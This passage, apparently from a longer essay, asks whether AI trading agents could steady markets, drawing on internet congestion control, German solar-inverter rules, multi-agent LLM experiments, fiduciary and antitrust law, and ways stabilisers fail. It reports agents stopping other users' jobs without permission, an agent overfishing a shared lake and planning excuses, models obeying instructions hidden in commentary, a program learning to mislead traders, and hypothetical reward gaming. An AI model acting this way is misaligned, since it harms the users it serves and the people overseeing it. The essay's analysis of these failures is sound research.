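packets in transit. With the standard values, 1 and 1/2, this is 2T. A sender that cuts by only a quarter has 4T, so its share of the line rises from half to two thirds and the other's falls to one third. If both cut by a quarter, they are back at 50 packets each, but the line now drops packets every 12.5 round trips instead of every 25. If neither ever cuts, nothing in the rule prevents another collapse.

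The temptation is therefore real, but usually small for an ordinary user. Rewriting part of an operating system is a lot of work for a somewhat faster download. A company that writes its own networking software and serves millions of viewers has much more to gain from a better rule, and can deploy it widely at once.

The search for better rules began with using delay as a signal of congestion. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* traces this idea to TCP Vegas, a 1994 design that slows down when packets start to take longer, before the network loses any. Slowing down early is better countercyclical behaviour than waiting for a loss, but it puts a Vegas sender at a disadvantage when it shares a line with a sender that waits. The other sender keeps filling the queue, the delay grows, and the Vegas sender gives up more and more of the line's capacity. The stabilising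 firms in *Agent Bazaar* lost their customers to price cutters in much the same way.

Google's BBR, which YouTube adopted, estimates the capacity of the line and the shortest possible delay, and sends data at a matching rate. The original version reacted very little to lost packets. In 2019, Ranysha Ware and colleagues examined measurements in which a single BBR connection took about 40% of a line even when competing with 16 conventional ones, though an equal share would have been about 6%. Google has since revised BBR, partly to make it share better. Google probably didn't design BBR to take more than its share, which makes the case more worrying for AI agents, because it shows that developers who improve results for their own users can upset a balance without meaning to.

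Learned rules have had a similar problem. Xudong Liao and colleagues, who published a learned system called Astraea in 2024, noted that developers had trained earlier systems to improve the performance of a single connection. That training did not teach a sender to leave room for others. Liao's team trained several competing senders together and rewarded them for converging on fair, steady shares. In tests, the senders divided a line almost equally. As with the mixed rewards described earlier, the developers achieved fairness by adding it to the goal rather than getting it as a by-product of better performance.

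### The 50.2 Hz problem

When supply and demand on an electricity grid are out of balance, every connected device receives the same signal, a change in the frequency of the alternating current. In Europe, the current completes 50 cycles a second when supply matches demand. The frequency rises when power stations produce too much, because their generators speed up, and falls when they produce too little. A solar panel's inverter, which converts the panel's output to alternating current, can measure the frequency and respond without receiving any message.

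In 2005 and 2006, new German rules required small generators to switch off immediately if the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. A frequency that high means there is too much power, so the response was countercyclical. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, pointed out that it was also harmless because solar power played a negligible role at the time. By mid-2012, Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar power, roughly 70% of it on the low-voltage network where the rule applied.

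*Grid-related ancillary services*, a page by the German economics ministry (BMWi), says about 9 GW could have switched off at once on a sunny day. Döring gives a worst case of 14 GW. The European grid's reserve could replace a sudden loss of 3 GW.

Suppose a surplus of 2 GW has pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz. If 9 GW of solar power disconnects, the surplus becomes a shortage of 7 GW, more than twice what the reserve can cover. In the loop-gain model, this is a reaction of −4.5, and anything below −1 makes the next swing larger than the last. Plants supplying 27 GW, mostly wind, biomass and small hydroelectric, would also shut down if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. This would be procyclical, because it would remove power during a shortage.

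Döring notes that the frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European grid failure in 2006, when there were far fewer solar panels.

An ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), required grid operators to change existing inverters so that, where possible, they reduced their output gradually as the frequency rose. Older models on the low-voltage network that could only switch off received one of eight thresholds, from 50.3 to 51.0 Hz in steps of 0.1 Hz. Operators had to spread these thresholds evenly over the affected capacity in each region. FNN, the German forum that writes the technical rules, had proposed assigning the thresholds at random by type of inverter in its *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011).

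If the 9 GW were divided equally among eight thresholds, each would control about 1.1 GW. A surplus of 2 GW would then switch off the inverters set to 50.3 Hz and, if the frequency kept rising, those set to 50.4 Hz. These two groups would remove slightly more than the surplus, and the other six would stay on. The ordinance also required these inverters to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, to keep them from switching on and off repeatedly.

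The owners of the panels had little reason to resist, because they did not pay for the change and could lose their guaranteed electricity price if they refused to cooperate. FNN expected the change to cost between €65 million and €175 million. The work was complete by the end of 2018, according to *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018), a study for the economics ministry. The programme covered about 500,000 installations totalling 14.5 GW.

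Operators did not know the settings of every inverter, so Döring and colleagues estimated that between 2.65 and 3.35 GW on the low-voltage network could still switch off too early, compared with a European target of at most 3.16 GW. They were also unsure how inverters with different thresholds would behave together, because the rules did not specify how quickly each had to react. Most other countries with similar equipment had not begun retrofitting.

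A shared signal also protects only against the problem it measures. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, attributes the April 2025 blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal to many interacting factors, including rapid rises in voltage and generators that disconnected one after another. Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place. When the frequency fell, automatic systems cut off customers as planned, but this could not stop the blackout because the underlying problem was excess voltage.

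### Five agents and a lake

An agent that draws on a common pool usually has to decide how much to give up, whereas an inverter does not. The best-known test of language models in this position is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five copies of the same model share a resource and can talk to each other about how much to take. In one version they fish in a lake, where the stock left after each month's catch doubles, up to 100 tonnes.

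If the lake is full, the five agents can take 10 tonnes each, because the 50 tonnes left will grow back to 100. If they take 12 each, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20, which grow to 40, too few for everyone to take 12 in the third.

The stock can collapse even if no agent ever takes more than 10 tonnes a month. If a disease kills 5 tonnes and the agents keep taking a total of 50 a month, the stock falls to 90 tonnes, then 80, then 60, then 20. The shortfall doubles every month, so the loop gain is 2. The agents can hold the stock steady if each takes a tenth of it every month, but to restore it they have to take less than that for a while. Like the internet rule, this proportional rule makes each agent take less when the shared resource is under strain, and it works only if all or most of them follow it.

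In 2024, only the largest and most powerful models ever kept the resource going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Conversation between the agents was important to these successes. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to a cooperating group, inequality grew and cooperation sometimes collapsed.

The agents did much better when Piatti and colleagues prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt told agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and gave the amount. The prompt may therefore have helped by giving a sustainable limit to agents that already wanted to cooperate but could not work one out, rather than by prompting moral reasoning.

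### One agent each, or one for everyone

Newer models can do such calculations easily but still have trouble sharing a resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that each served a different user, as most agents do, with a single coordinating agent that received everyone's requests.

In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models, and their jobs together exceeded it. In the second, programmers wanted their changes tested and merged before a software release. In the third, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. For the first two settings, the scores below are percentages of the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

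| Setting | Claude Opus 5, separate agents | Claude Opus 5, coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5, separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

The separate agents in the table could message each other. Without messages, they scored 7% and 2% on the shared budget. In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or made a booking together, and one user made a special request. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

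These failures only partly resemble a congestion collapse. In the budget setting, many agents did too little. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents, on the other hand, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because some agent was setting priorities, but the users who lost their jobs would be unlikely to welcome it.

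Simple rules fixed much of this. When Paliskara and colleagues told the programmers' agents how changes ranked in importance, Opus 5 agents scored about 97%, higher than the coordinator. Sonnet 5 agents matched that when also told to drop the least important change. At the clinic, a few instructions, including one that ruled out alternatives to a same-day visit, raised the scores to 95% and 92%. In the food and booking setting, agents commonly failed by completing the order before reading their messages. Blocking checkout until the agent had read them fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers only reran them.

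The comparison slightly favors the coordinator, because it has all the information and no competing loyalties. Rival firms probably wouldn't hand their orders to one agent. The results with added rules are more relevant to them, because each user kept a separate agent and the group still outperformed the coordinator.

### Nine agents, one server

Agents can also fail when they all follow the same good advice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice between two servers. Server A could handle six jobs per round and server B two, so the group could in principle finish in two rounds.

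In a test with a small GPT-6 model, every agent could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 chose server A in the first round, and ten had to try again. All ten saw that server B had been idle and switched to it, but B could take only two of them. The remaining eight then returned to A. The agents finished sooner when they could not see the request counts.

In a later test, A had just recovered from a failure, but the official report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had jobs left and one more chance to run them. They also saw a record of a successful request to A. In all 24 runs in which Claude Haiku 5.5 had both this record and a description of how A might recover, all nine agents chose A. Six jobs succeeded, three failed and B went unused. Each agent had chosen badly even for itself, because with the other eight at A, it had a two-in-three chance of a place there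 and was certain of one at B.

If each agent had chosen B at random with probability 2/9, the group would have completed about 7.4 of a possible 8 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues got part of this benefit simply by giving each agent a number without saying what it was for. When all the agents in a group had the same number, they crowded together, but when the numbers differed, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread their requests and completed more jobs. The overall proportion of requests going to each server barely changed, so the gain came from identical agents no longer all reacting the same way, as with the inverters.

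### Why prices are harder than packets

Trading agents meant to stabilise a market could use this last idea fairly easily, for example through random delays or the varied risk settings that Kohli tested. The other conditions that helped engineers are harder to reproduce in a market.

A grid frequency of 50.2 Hz always means too much power, and a lost packet usually means a full queue, so a designer can decide in advance how every device should react. But a falling price can reflect forced selling or bad news, and a trading agent usually cannot tell which. An exchange could help by publishing a separate measure of forced selling, though it would need to know why traders sell.

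Defaults are also weaker in trading. Senders and inverters follow rules that a few manufacturers and software developers install and most owners never change. The owner of a trading agent is likely to look at its results every day, and can override a cautious instruction by writing a single sentence.

The owner also has a stronger reason to do so. In the two-sender example, cheating raised a sender's share of the line by a third, and the honest sender still got its data through, but more slowly. A heavily indebted fund that sells before others in a crash may avoid bankruptcy, while one that holds back may not survive to benefit from the recovery.

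## Who bears the cost when an agent stabilises

A fund that holds its bonds through a crash takes the risk alone, while everyone else who owns them benefits from the steadier price. Suppose that stabilising costs the fund's owner c and is worth B to the market as a whole, and that the owner receives a share m of that benefit. Stabilising then pays for the owner only if

mB > c.

A fund meets the participation condition, meaning it gains from stabilising the market, only if mB > c, where m is its market share, B is the benefit to the whole market and c is the fund's cost. If c is 1 and B is 20, m has to be above 5%. A fund with a 2% share gets back 0.4 and so loses 0.6, even though the market as a whole gains 19. If fifty such funds all acted, each would pay 1 and receive 20, but each could still save 0.6 by leaving the stabilising to the other 49, which economists call free riding.

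B also shrinks as more agents take part. In the loop-gain model, raising damping agents' share of trading from 20% to 21% cuts the total price move from 7.1 to 6.4 times the shock, while going from 50% to 51% only cuts it from 1.54 to 1.50. If benefits are proportional to the reduction in the price move and the first step is worth 20, the second is worth about 1. At a cost of 1 per step, the market gains from every step up to about 50%. Owners with a 5% share would stop at about 20%, and owners with a 25% share at about 31%. In theory, self-interest could prevent a runaway, but in a market of 5% owners, prices would still move by about seven times each shock. Even this result assumes that agents know how many others are damping.

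### Repeated dealing and large positions

Free riding is harder when the same few traders trade in the same market repeatedly. In *Episodic Liquidity Crises*, Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan model two large traders who each sometimes have to sell a big block of an asset quickly. When one does, the other can sell too, push the price down and buy back more cheaply, or it can hold off, giving up a profit now in exchange for the same favour later.

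The profit from exploiting a sale grows with the square of its size. If future favours are worth 9, a trader will hold off for a sale of size 2, which would earn 4, but not for a sale of size 4, which would earn 16. Cooperation therefore fails in the largest sales and resumes afterwards. When sale sizes follow a normal distribution, the weakest relationship that supports any restraint protects sales up to about 1.4 standard deviations, leaving roughly one in six unprotected.

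Carlin and colleagues give an example from August 2004, when Citigroup sold €11 billion of European government bonds within minutes. According to rival traders, it bought some of them back at lower prices less than an hour later. Other bond houses complained that Citigroup had broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market.

Cooperation also requires the traders to need each other about equally. In one of the model's examples, it is impossible if either has more than about 64% of the business, because the smaller one would rarely need the favour returned. On an anonymous exchange, an AI agent cannot tell which rival sold ahead of it, so it cannot refuse that rival the favour next time. Even successful cooperation only stops traders from joining the selling and does not make anyone buy.

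A large position raises m directly. Giannetti and Saidi (2017), in *Shock Propagation and Banking Structure*, studied which banks kept lending to troubled US industries between 1990 and 2013. Banks that had made a larger share of an industry's loans were more likely to extend new credit when that industry was in distress. The effect was stronger where fire sales were a greater risk, for example because the industry's equipment had little use outside it. Industries with more concentrated lending also had fewer bankruptcies.

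Giannetti and Saidi argue that big lenders' better knowledge of their industries does not explain the results, because they also held when a bank had gained its market share through a recent merger. They found no similar effect for an industry's share of the bank's own loans, a common sign of expertise. *Shock absorbers and transmitters* (Iyer et al., 2022) did find such an effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's exposure to a distressed sector raised credit to firms there by about 5%. The studies differ on which kind of stake matters, but lenders with more at stake lent more in both.

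### A provider that serves most of the market

A company whose model runs most of the agents in a market might seem in the position of a dominant lender. A crash would hurt many of its customers, so it should want its agents to prevent one. It could also change the default behaviour of all its agents at once, much as Berkeley Unix did for computers on the early internet.

But the provider sells the model and does not own the portfolios. Suppose a cautious default would cost its customers $10 million and save the whole market $200 million, with 60% of the savings going to those customers. They would gain $110 million overall. If the provider's revenue rises by one cent for every dollar its customers gain, it earns an extra $1.1 million. With $100 million a year in fees, it would lose that much if just over 1% of its business left. Every customer has a reason to leave for a rival whose agents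 sell first.

The provider would have more reason to care if it shared in trading profits or had to compensate customers for losses. It might also fear for its reputation or expect new regulation after a crash. Liability is still unsettled. Breeden listed it among the open questions for agents that make payments, and said that current regulatory frameworks for payments and trading "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

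A large market share also makes agents more alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a small GPT-5.4 model choose between two identical roads each day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents on that road, so an even split gave 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of agents chose the other road and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. Two other model families shifted in the same direction without getting stuck in this pattern.

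Because of this uniformity, the agents' users would have had longer trips than the other drivers. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's only 44, because the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The average for the whole group, 71 minutes, does not show this difference.

A provider could use its scale to spread its agents out. In groups of 20 agents, trips averaged 71 minutes when no agent got the warning, 95 when they all did, and 65 when five did and the others saw only the previous day's travel times. Giving each agent a different number had a similar effect in Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, though not with Claude Haiku 5.5.

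The provider would have to coordinate its agents deliberately, since agents don't coordinate just because they share a provider. In Paliskara and colleagues' tests, the separate agents did worse than the coordinator even though they ran on the same model. So a dominant provider has unusual power to steady a market, but its finances give it only a weak reason to use that power.

### Running out of money before the price recovers

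Stabilising is sometimes profitable. Someone who buys a share worth $100 for $90 during a market panic helps steady the price, and earns $10 if it recovers before they have to sell. Economists call traders who bet against a wrong price arbitrageurs. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why arbitrageurs can fail to correct a price when it is most wrong.

In the model, fund managers invest other people's money in an asset that is certain to be worth 1 in the end. Frightened traders are selling, and without the managers the price would be 0.70. The managers invest all their capital, 0.20, which lifts the price to 0.90. Then the panic deepens, and without the managers the price would be 0.60. Their holdings lose value, and investors who see the loss may withdraw money. The new price is 0.60 plus whatever capital the managers have left.

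| What investors do after the loss | Managers' remaining capital | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the lost money | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Neither add nor withdraw money | 0.171 | 0.771 |
| Withdraw 20 cents for each dollar lost | 0.164 | 0.764 |
| Withdraw $2 for each dollar lost | 0 | 0.60 |

The third row is Shleifer and Vishny's example, and the second and fourth follow from the same equations. In the third row, the managers have to sell about 4% of their holdings just before the asset gains 31%. Most of the damage comes from the loss itself, since the withdrawals lower the price by less than 0.01. In the last row, the withdrawals leave the managers with nothing, and the price is as low as it would be without them.

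Investors can reasonably withdraw after a loss because they cannot tell whether the panic has worsened, which is a reason to stay, or the manager is incompetent. The owner of a trading agent has the same problem and can usually withdraw money faster. Some hedge funds lock up investors' money for one to three years, which protects the strategy but can leave investors stuck with a bad manager. Managers may also sell before they are forced to because they fear later withdrawals.

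### When leaning against a panic pays

Suppose an agent buys the $100 share for $90, and the price may drop to $76 before it recovers. If the owner would sell at that point, they would lose $14, so the purchase is profitable on average only if the chance of such a drop is below 10/24, or about 42%. An owner who is certain to wait earns $10 either way. Buying during a panic therefore suits owners who have little debt, whose money nobody can demand back, and who have good reason to think that the sellers are forced to sell.

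An agent that cares only about profit may also join a panic before it counters it. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) shows that when one trader has to sell, others sell too and buy back later, which makes the price fall too far. An agent that does this is countercyclical only when it buys back, near the bottom.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators could destabilise prices only if they lost money on average, which he thought implausible. By that argument alone, competition would favour stabilising agents. Shleifer and Vishny agree that arbitrageurs earn money on average, but in their model arbitrageurs lose money when prices are furthest from the true value. Customers who choose an agent by its recent results may therefore abandon a good one.

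Suppose an agent keeps 20% of a portfolio in cash, at a cost of 1% of the portfolio a year in missed returns. In a crash, it spends the cash on shares for 30% less than they are worth, which eventually earns 8.6% of the portfolio. If a crash comes one year in five, the reserve earns an average of 1.7% a year, more than it costs. But about half of all three-year periods contain no crash, and in those the agent looks worse than its rivals.

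Competition probably would not remove every agent that buys in a crash. As some leave, prices fall further in a crash and the remaining agents earn more by buying. *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, by Hombert and Thesmar, presents a model in which some arbitrageurs always receive funding, and predicts that those with stable funding recover more strongly after losses. Agents with patient owners could survive for the same reason, though there may be too few of them to absorb a large crash.

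### What an agent owes its user

An agent that buys during a panic because it expects a profit is serving its user, but knowingly giving up the user's money to help the market is harder to justify.

US investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to act in the client's best interest and not put their own interests first. Under 2019 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, adviser and client can shape this duty by agreement if the client gives informed consent, but they cannot waive it entirely. Brokers have a duty of best execution, which requires them to use reasonable diligence to get the customer a price as favourable as market conditions allow. EU and UK rules similarly require firms to take all sufficient steps to get the best result, taking into account costs, speed and the likelihood of completing the trade.

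The duty of best execution covers how a firm carries out an order. A broker's agent would probably violate it by waiting a day to protect the market after being told to sell at once, but probably not by selling slowly if the user had chosen that strategy. Selling slowly may not cost the user anything, since a large, hurried sale lowers the seller's own price. Each party's duties are less clear when a customer writes the instructions, a broker provides the account and another company supplies the model.

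The case for strict loyalty rests largely on trust. Users cannot check most of what an agent does, and if it could give up returns for stability, they could not tell a public-spirited trade from a bad one. A provider could abuse this, for instance by having small customers' agents buy what a large client wanted to sell. The agent may also mistake a price drop caused by bad news for one caused by forced selling. Whoever happened to use that agent, perhaps someone saving for retirement, would bear the cost, while the indebted funds whose selling caused the drop would benefit.

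However, strict loyalty to each client can leave all clients poorer, as it did with the hundred funds, whose owners would have gained from a common limit on debt. Duties to clients already have such limits. A broker may not manipulate a price for a client, and a manager who stops selling during a trading halt is not disloyal. A common rule also means that no user loses out by showing restraint while rivals carry on as before.

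Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different decisions. Loyalty to the user is the better standard for choices an agent makes alone, while a common obligation can justify limits that apply to everyone. Neither argument supports an agent secretly spending its user's money on its own idea of the public good.

Consent would remove the secrecy. People may give up returns for a cause, as some investors in ethical funds do. An honest disclosure would cover when the agent will hold back, what this could cost and who benefits. It might state that after a 7% fall in the market the agent may spread a sale over five days, at an expected cost of 0.1% of the portfolio a year. Consent may not be enough for US workplace pension plans, whose managers must by law act solely to pay benefits and reasonable expenses.

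Consent does not stop free riding either, because a well-informed user with a tiny m has good reason to refuse. The rule could be designed to take effect only once agents that account for, say, 30% of trading have joined. That would protect users from paying alone, but each would still prefer that others make up the 30%. More users would take part if the rule were the default setting, but leaving a default unchanged is weak evidence of informed consent.

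### A stability rule or a cartel

Competitors who solve the free-riding problem by agreeing to hold back may break competition law. This matters because customers can end up paying more, as with the price floor in *Agent Bazaar*. With 30 customers a day, the trained firms' price of about $2 would cost customers some $7,300 a year more than a price that just covered a firm's costs before tax. Customers were still better off than after a price war, when the surviving firms charged much more, but worse off than with several healthy firms charging close to their costs.

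Repeated dealing has the same drawback. Carlin and colleagues call their two cooperating traders a "cartel" and point out that they could charge outsiders a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

Even buying from distressed sellers can be illegal if competitors plan it together. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a programme in which oil companies bought surplus "distress" gasoline before it could push prices down. They paid the going market price and assigned each seller a buyer from the group. The Court held that any combination with the purpose and effect of "raising, depressing, fixing, pegging, or stabilizing" a price was illegal in itself. It made no difference that the companies did not control the market or that they wanted to end harmful competition. Officials' tacit approval was no defence either, because the companies had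 not used the formal exemption procedure that the law then provided.

The ruling concerns agreements, so it does not apply to a firm that decides by itself to buy during a panic. US courts have also let securities regulation take precedence over competition law where the two clearly conflict, so a trading limit that a regulator has approved is legally safer than one that brokers arrange privately.

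A shared model makes it harder to say what counts as an agreement. A California law, AB 325, has restricted common pricing algorithms since 1 January 2026. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, an algorithm is common if two or more users have it and it uses competitors' data to set prices or other terms. Paul, Weiss' *California restricts use of common pricing algorithms* notes that the law makes no exception for public data. The California Legislature's *AB 325* makes it illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. A provider that told every shop's agent never to follow a rival's price cut could therefore be taking a legal risk, although someone would still have to prove the conspiracy.

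Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a public agreement by four AI companies to slow their technology. The companies made the agreement for safety reasons, but the plaintiffs call it an illegal pact at customers' expense. Unlike the oil companies, the AI companies then took the formal route of seeking an exemption from competition law, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported.

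Who makes a rule is therefore one sign of whether it serves stability. A regulator or exchange can publish a rule, apply it to every firm and withdraw it if it does harm, whereas a private understanding among competitors gives outsiders no say. The rule's content also matters. A limit on how fast agents may sell that applies only under stress still lets trading determine where the price settles, but a minimum price does not. A rule that resists price falls but allows rises will tend to favour sellers.

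A change in costs would help distinguish a cartel from firms that are only avoiding a price war. If the unit cost in Agent Bazaar fell from $1 to 50 cents, firms avoiding a price war would gradually lower their prices, while a cartel would stay at $2. If the firms took 100 days to go from $2 to $1.50 in equal steps, customers would pay about $750 more than if the price had dropped at once. The rule would be worth having only if the price wars it prevented would have cost customers more than that.

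## How stabilising agents fail, and how to test them

Agents that never collude and always act countercyclically can still make a market less stable by reacting too strongly. In the loop-gain model, suppose every agent answers each price move with a reaction of −1.2. A fall of $1 then leads to a rise of $1.20, a fall of $1.44 and a rise of $1.73. After ten reactions, the price move is about six times as large as the original shock.

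It helps if only a random half of the agents respond to each move, because their combined reaction is then −0.6. The moves then shrink to 60 cents, 36 cents and so on, and the price settles about 63 cents below where it started.

### Acting on old prices

Delay can turn a sensible reaction into an overcorrection. Suppose a share is $1 too cheap, and in each round agents buy enough to close 80% of the gap they see. If they see current prices, the gap is 20 cents after one round and 4 cents after two. If they see prices that are two rounds old, they keep buying after the gap has closed. The share swings to $1.56 too expensive, then $2.15 too cheap, then $3.20 too expensive.

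In general, if agents close a fraction k of the gap as it stood d rounds ago, the swings die out only if

k < 2 × sin(π/(4d + 2)).

The limit on k is 2 without delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.62 with two rounds and 0.35 with four. Staggering the agents' actions keeps k below the limit. If only a third of the agents act in each round, k falls from 0.8 to about 0.27, and the share price overshoots by only 17 cents before settling, even when the agents see prices that are two rounds old.

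Agents built on language models can be very slow. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source framework in which several models debate each trade, and found that its fastest configuration took more than 240 seconds per decision. If an agent this slow had detected the E-mini's low at 2:45:28 on 6 May 2010, it would have sent its order after 2:49, when the price was already recovering, and would have added to the rebound.

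Randomising agents' timing or thresholds helps, as with the German inverters, but random errors in their judgement mostly cause needless trading. When Kohli added large random changes to agents' opinions, the agents turned over their portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once. This left clients worse off by the equivalent of 2.3% a year and made extreme falls larger.

Nobody has yet observed a market of AI stabilisers overcorrecting, but the agents in Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment did something similar when they all rushed to the idle server. Agents can also show too much restraint. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents with altruistic prompts sometimes harvested so little from a simulated common pool that they starved.

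### Defending a price that should change

A stabiliser can also fail by reacting to the wrong event, even if the strength of its reaction is right. In October 1990, Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which obliged it to keep the pound above about 2.78 German marks. Germany then raised interest rates after reunification, but Britain was in recession and needed lower ones, so the agreed exchange rate no longer suited its economy.

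On 16 September 1992, the Bank of England spent billions from its reserves buying pounds. The government raised interest rates from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%, but it stopped defending the pound that evening. The pound fell by more than a tenth within weeks. The Treasury later estimated that the defence cost £3.3 billion.

The pound would have had to fall anyway, but the defence concentrated the fall in a few weeks. A sudden fall can do more damage than a gradual one because people who borrowed expecting the price to hold all take losses at once and may have to sell. An agent that props up a share price after bad news creates the same danger for anyone who buys at that price.

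Governments and agents should sometimes resist such selling. Traders also sold the French franc heavily in 1992 and 1993. The franc fell after European governments widened its permitted range in August 1993, but it was back near its old range by the end of the year, whereas the pound stayed below its old floor for years. The two cases looked much alike during the selling, because an order to sell looks the same whether the seller has bad news, needs cash or expects others to sell.

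Language models can misjudge value in this way even with good information about it. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put them in a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the models received a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. The larger the models' share of the market, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With no random traders left, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

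Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary each round, all asserting that the estimate was 25–30% too high. With neutral commentary, every order had pushed the price towards the true value. With the new commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When all traders were language models, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

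The commentary told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow instructions hidden in their information. It also had only three runs per condition. Still, it shows that agents can use the same skill to steady a market or disrupt it, depending on whether they rely on the right estimate.

### Gaming the score

Hall mentions that a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game may circle endlessly collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. A stabilising agent could exploit its reward in a similar way. Suppose the agent earns $1,000 for each 1% price fall it reverses, and spends $300 to push the price down 1% and buy it back up. It would gain $700 each time it caused a fall and reversed it.

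A difference reward for the whole day would prevent this trick, because the fall would not have happened without the agent. A score based on market depth would need a different safeguard, since an agent could place large buy orders and cancel the orders whenever the price came close. These are predictions, because no published experiment seems to have shown a trained market stabiliser gaming its score.

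### Opponents who know the rule

Other traders can profit from a stabiliser whose behaviour they can predict. In 1992, speculators could bet against the pound with little risk because the Bank of England had to buy pounds at the exchange-rate floor. They could buy their pounds back at nearly the price they had sold them for if the floor held, and they made a large profit if it broke.

Suppose an agent always buys once a share has fallen 5% in a day, and its purchases lift the price by 2 percentage points. When the share is down 4.5%, a trader can sell a little to push the fall to 5%, buy just before the agent does, and sell once the agent's purchases have reduced the fall to 3%. Hall notes that some high-frequency traders already look for such opportunities by sending small orders and watching how others respond.

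Random thresholds and gradual purchases make this harder. But other buyers may return sooner if they know a stabiliser will be there, and a less predictable rule loses that advantage.

Learning programs can discover how to exploit another trader without being taught. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The program learned to mislead a trader that relied on the mood of the posts, and increased its own profit by about 50%. A stabiliser that reads the news to tell panic from bad news would be open to the same attack.

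An agent can exploit a common pool without predicting anything. *Social Priors* (2026) placed one antisocial agent among four restrained ones fishing a shared lake. In the first month, the antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average, while the others took 10 each. It kept taking more as the lake emptied, and sometimes planned its excuses in advance.

### Running out of money

An agent with $100 million that buys $10 million of shares for each 1% fall appears to work perfectly in small shocks, but it has nothing left to buy with after a fall of 10%. The firms that copied Long-Term Capital Management in the 1990s behaved similarly. Hall, then a young trader, recalls the general view that you should double a trade that went against you.

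In the loop-gain model, the total price move is about 7 times the shock when damping agents make up 20% of trading, and 25 times once they can no longer buy. If their lenders then force them to sell as strongly as everyone else, the loop gain returns to 1.2 and the fall has no limit. A stabiliser that trades with borrowed money can therefore be worse than none, because it adds another forced seller late in the crash.

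### Losing the trained behaviour

Later training can overwrite what a model has learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless examples weakened language models' refusal to help with dangerous requests, even though nobody intended this. Stabilising behaviour might fade in a similar way, but no experiment on market stabilisers has tested this.

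Rivals can also change a stabilising agent's behaviour. Hall points to opponent shaping, in which one agent acts to influence what another learns. For example, a large trader might make a stabiliser's early purchases lose money until the stabiliser learned to wait.

Even an agent that has forgotten nothing can meet conditions that its training did not cover. Long-Term Capital Management estimated its possible losses from data that did not go back as far as the 1987 crash, so losses like those of 1998 looked less likely than they were. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* suggests that developers still pay little attention to crashes. It rated 15 published designs for trading agents on anticipating a crash, reacting to it, limiting losses and recovering. Of the 60 ratings, 39 gave no credit and none gave full credit. The ratings are based on published descriptions, so the actual software may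 be safer.

### Matched shocks

To measure whether an agent stabilises a market, a tester can simulate the same shock twice, once with the agent and once without it, and compare the total price moves:

share of the move removed = 1 − (move with the agent/move without it).

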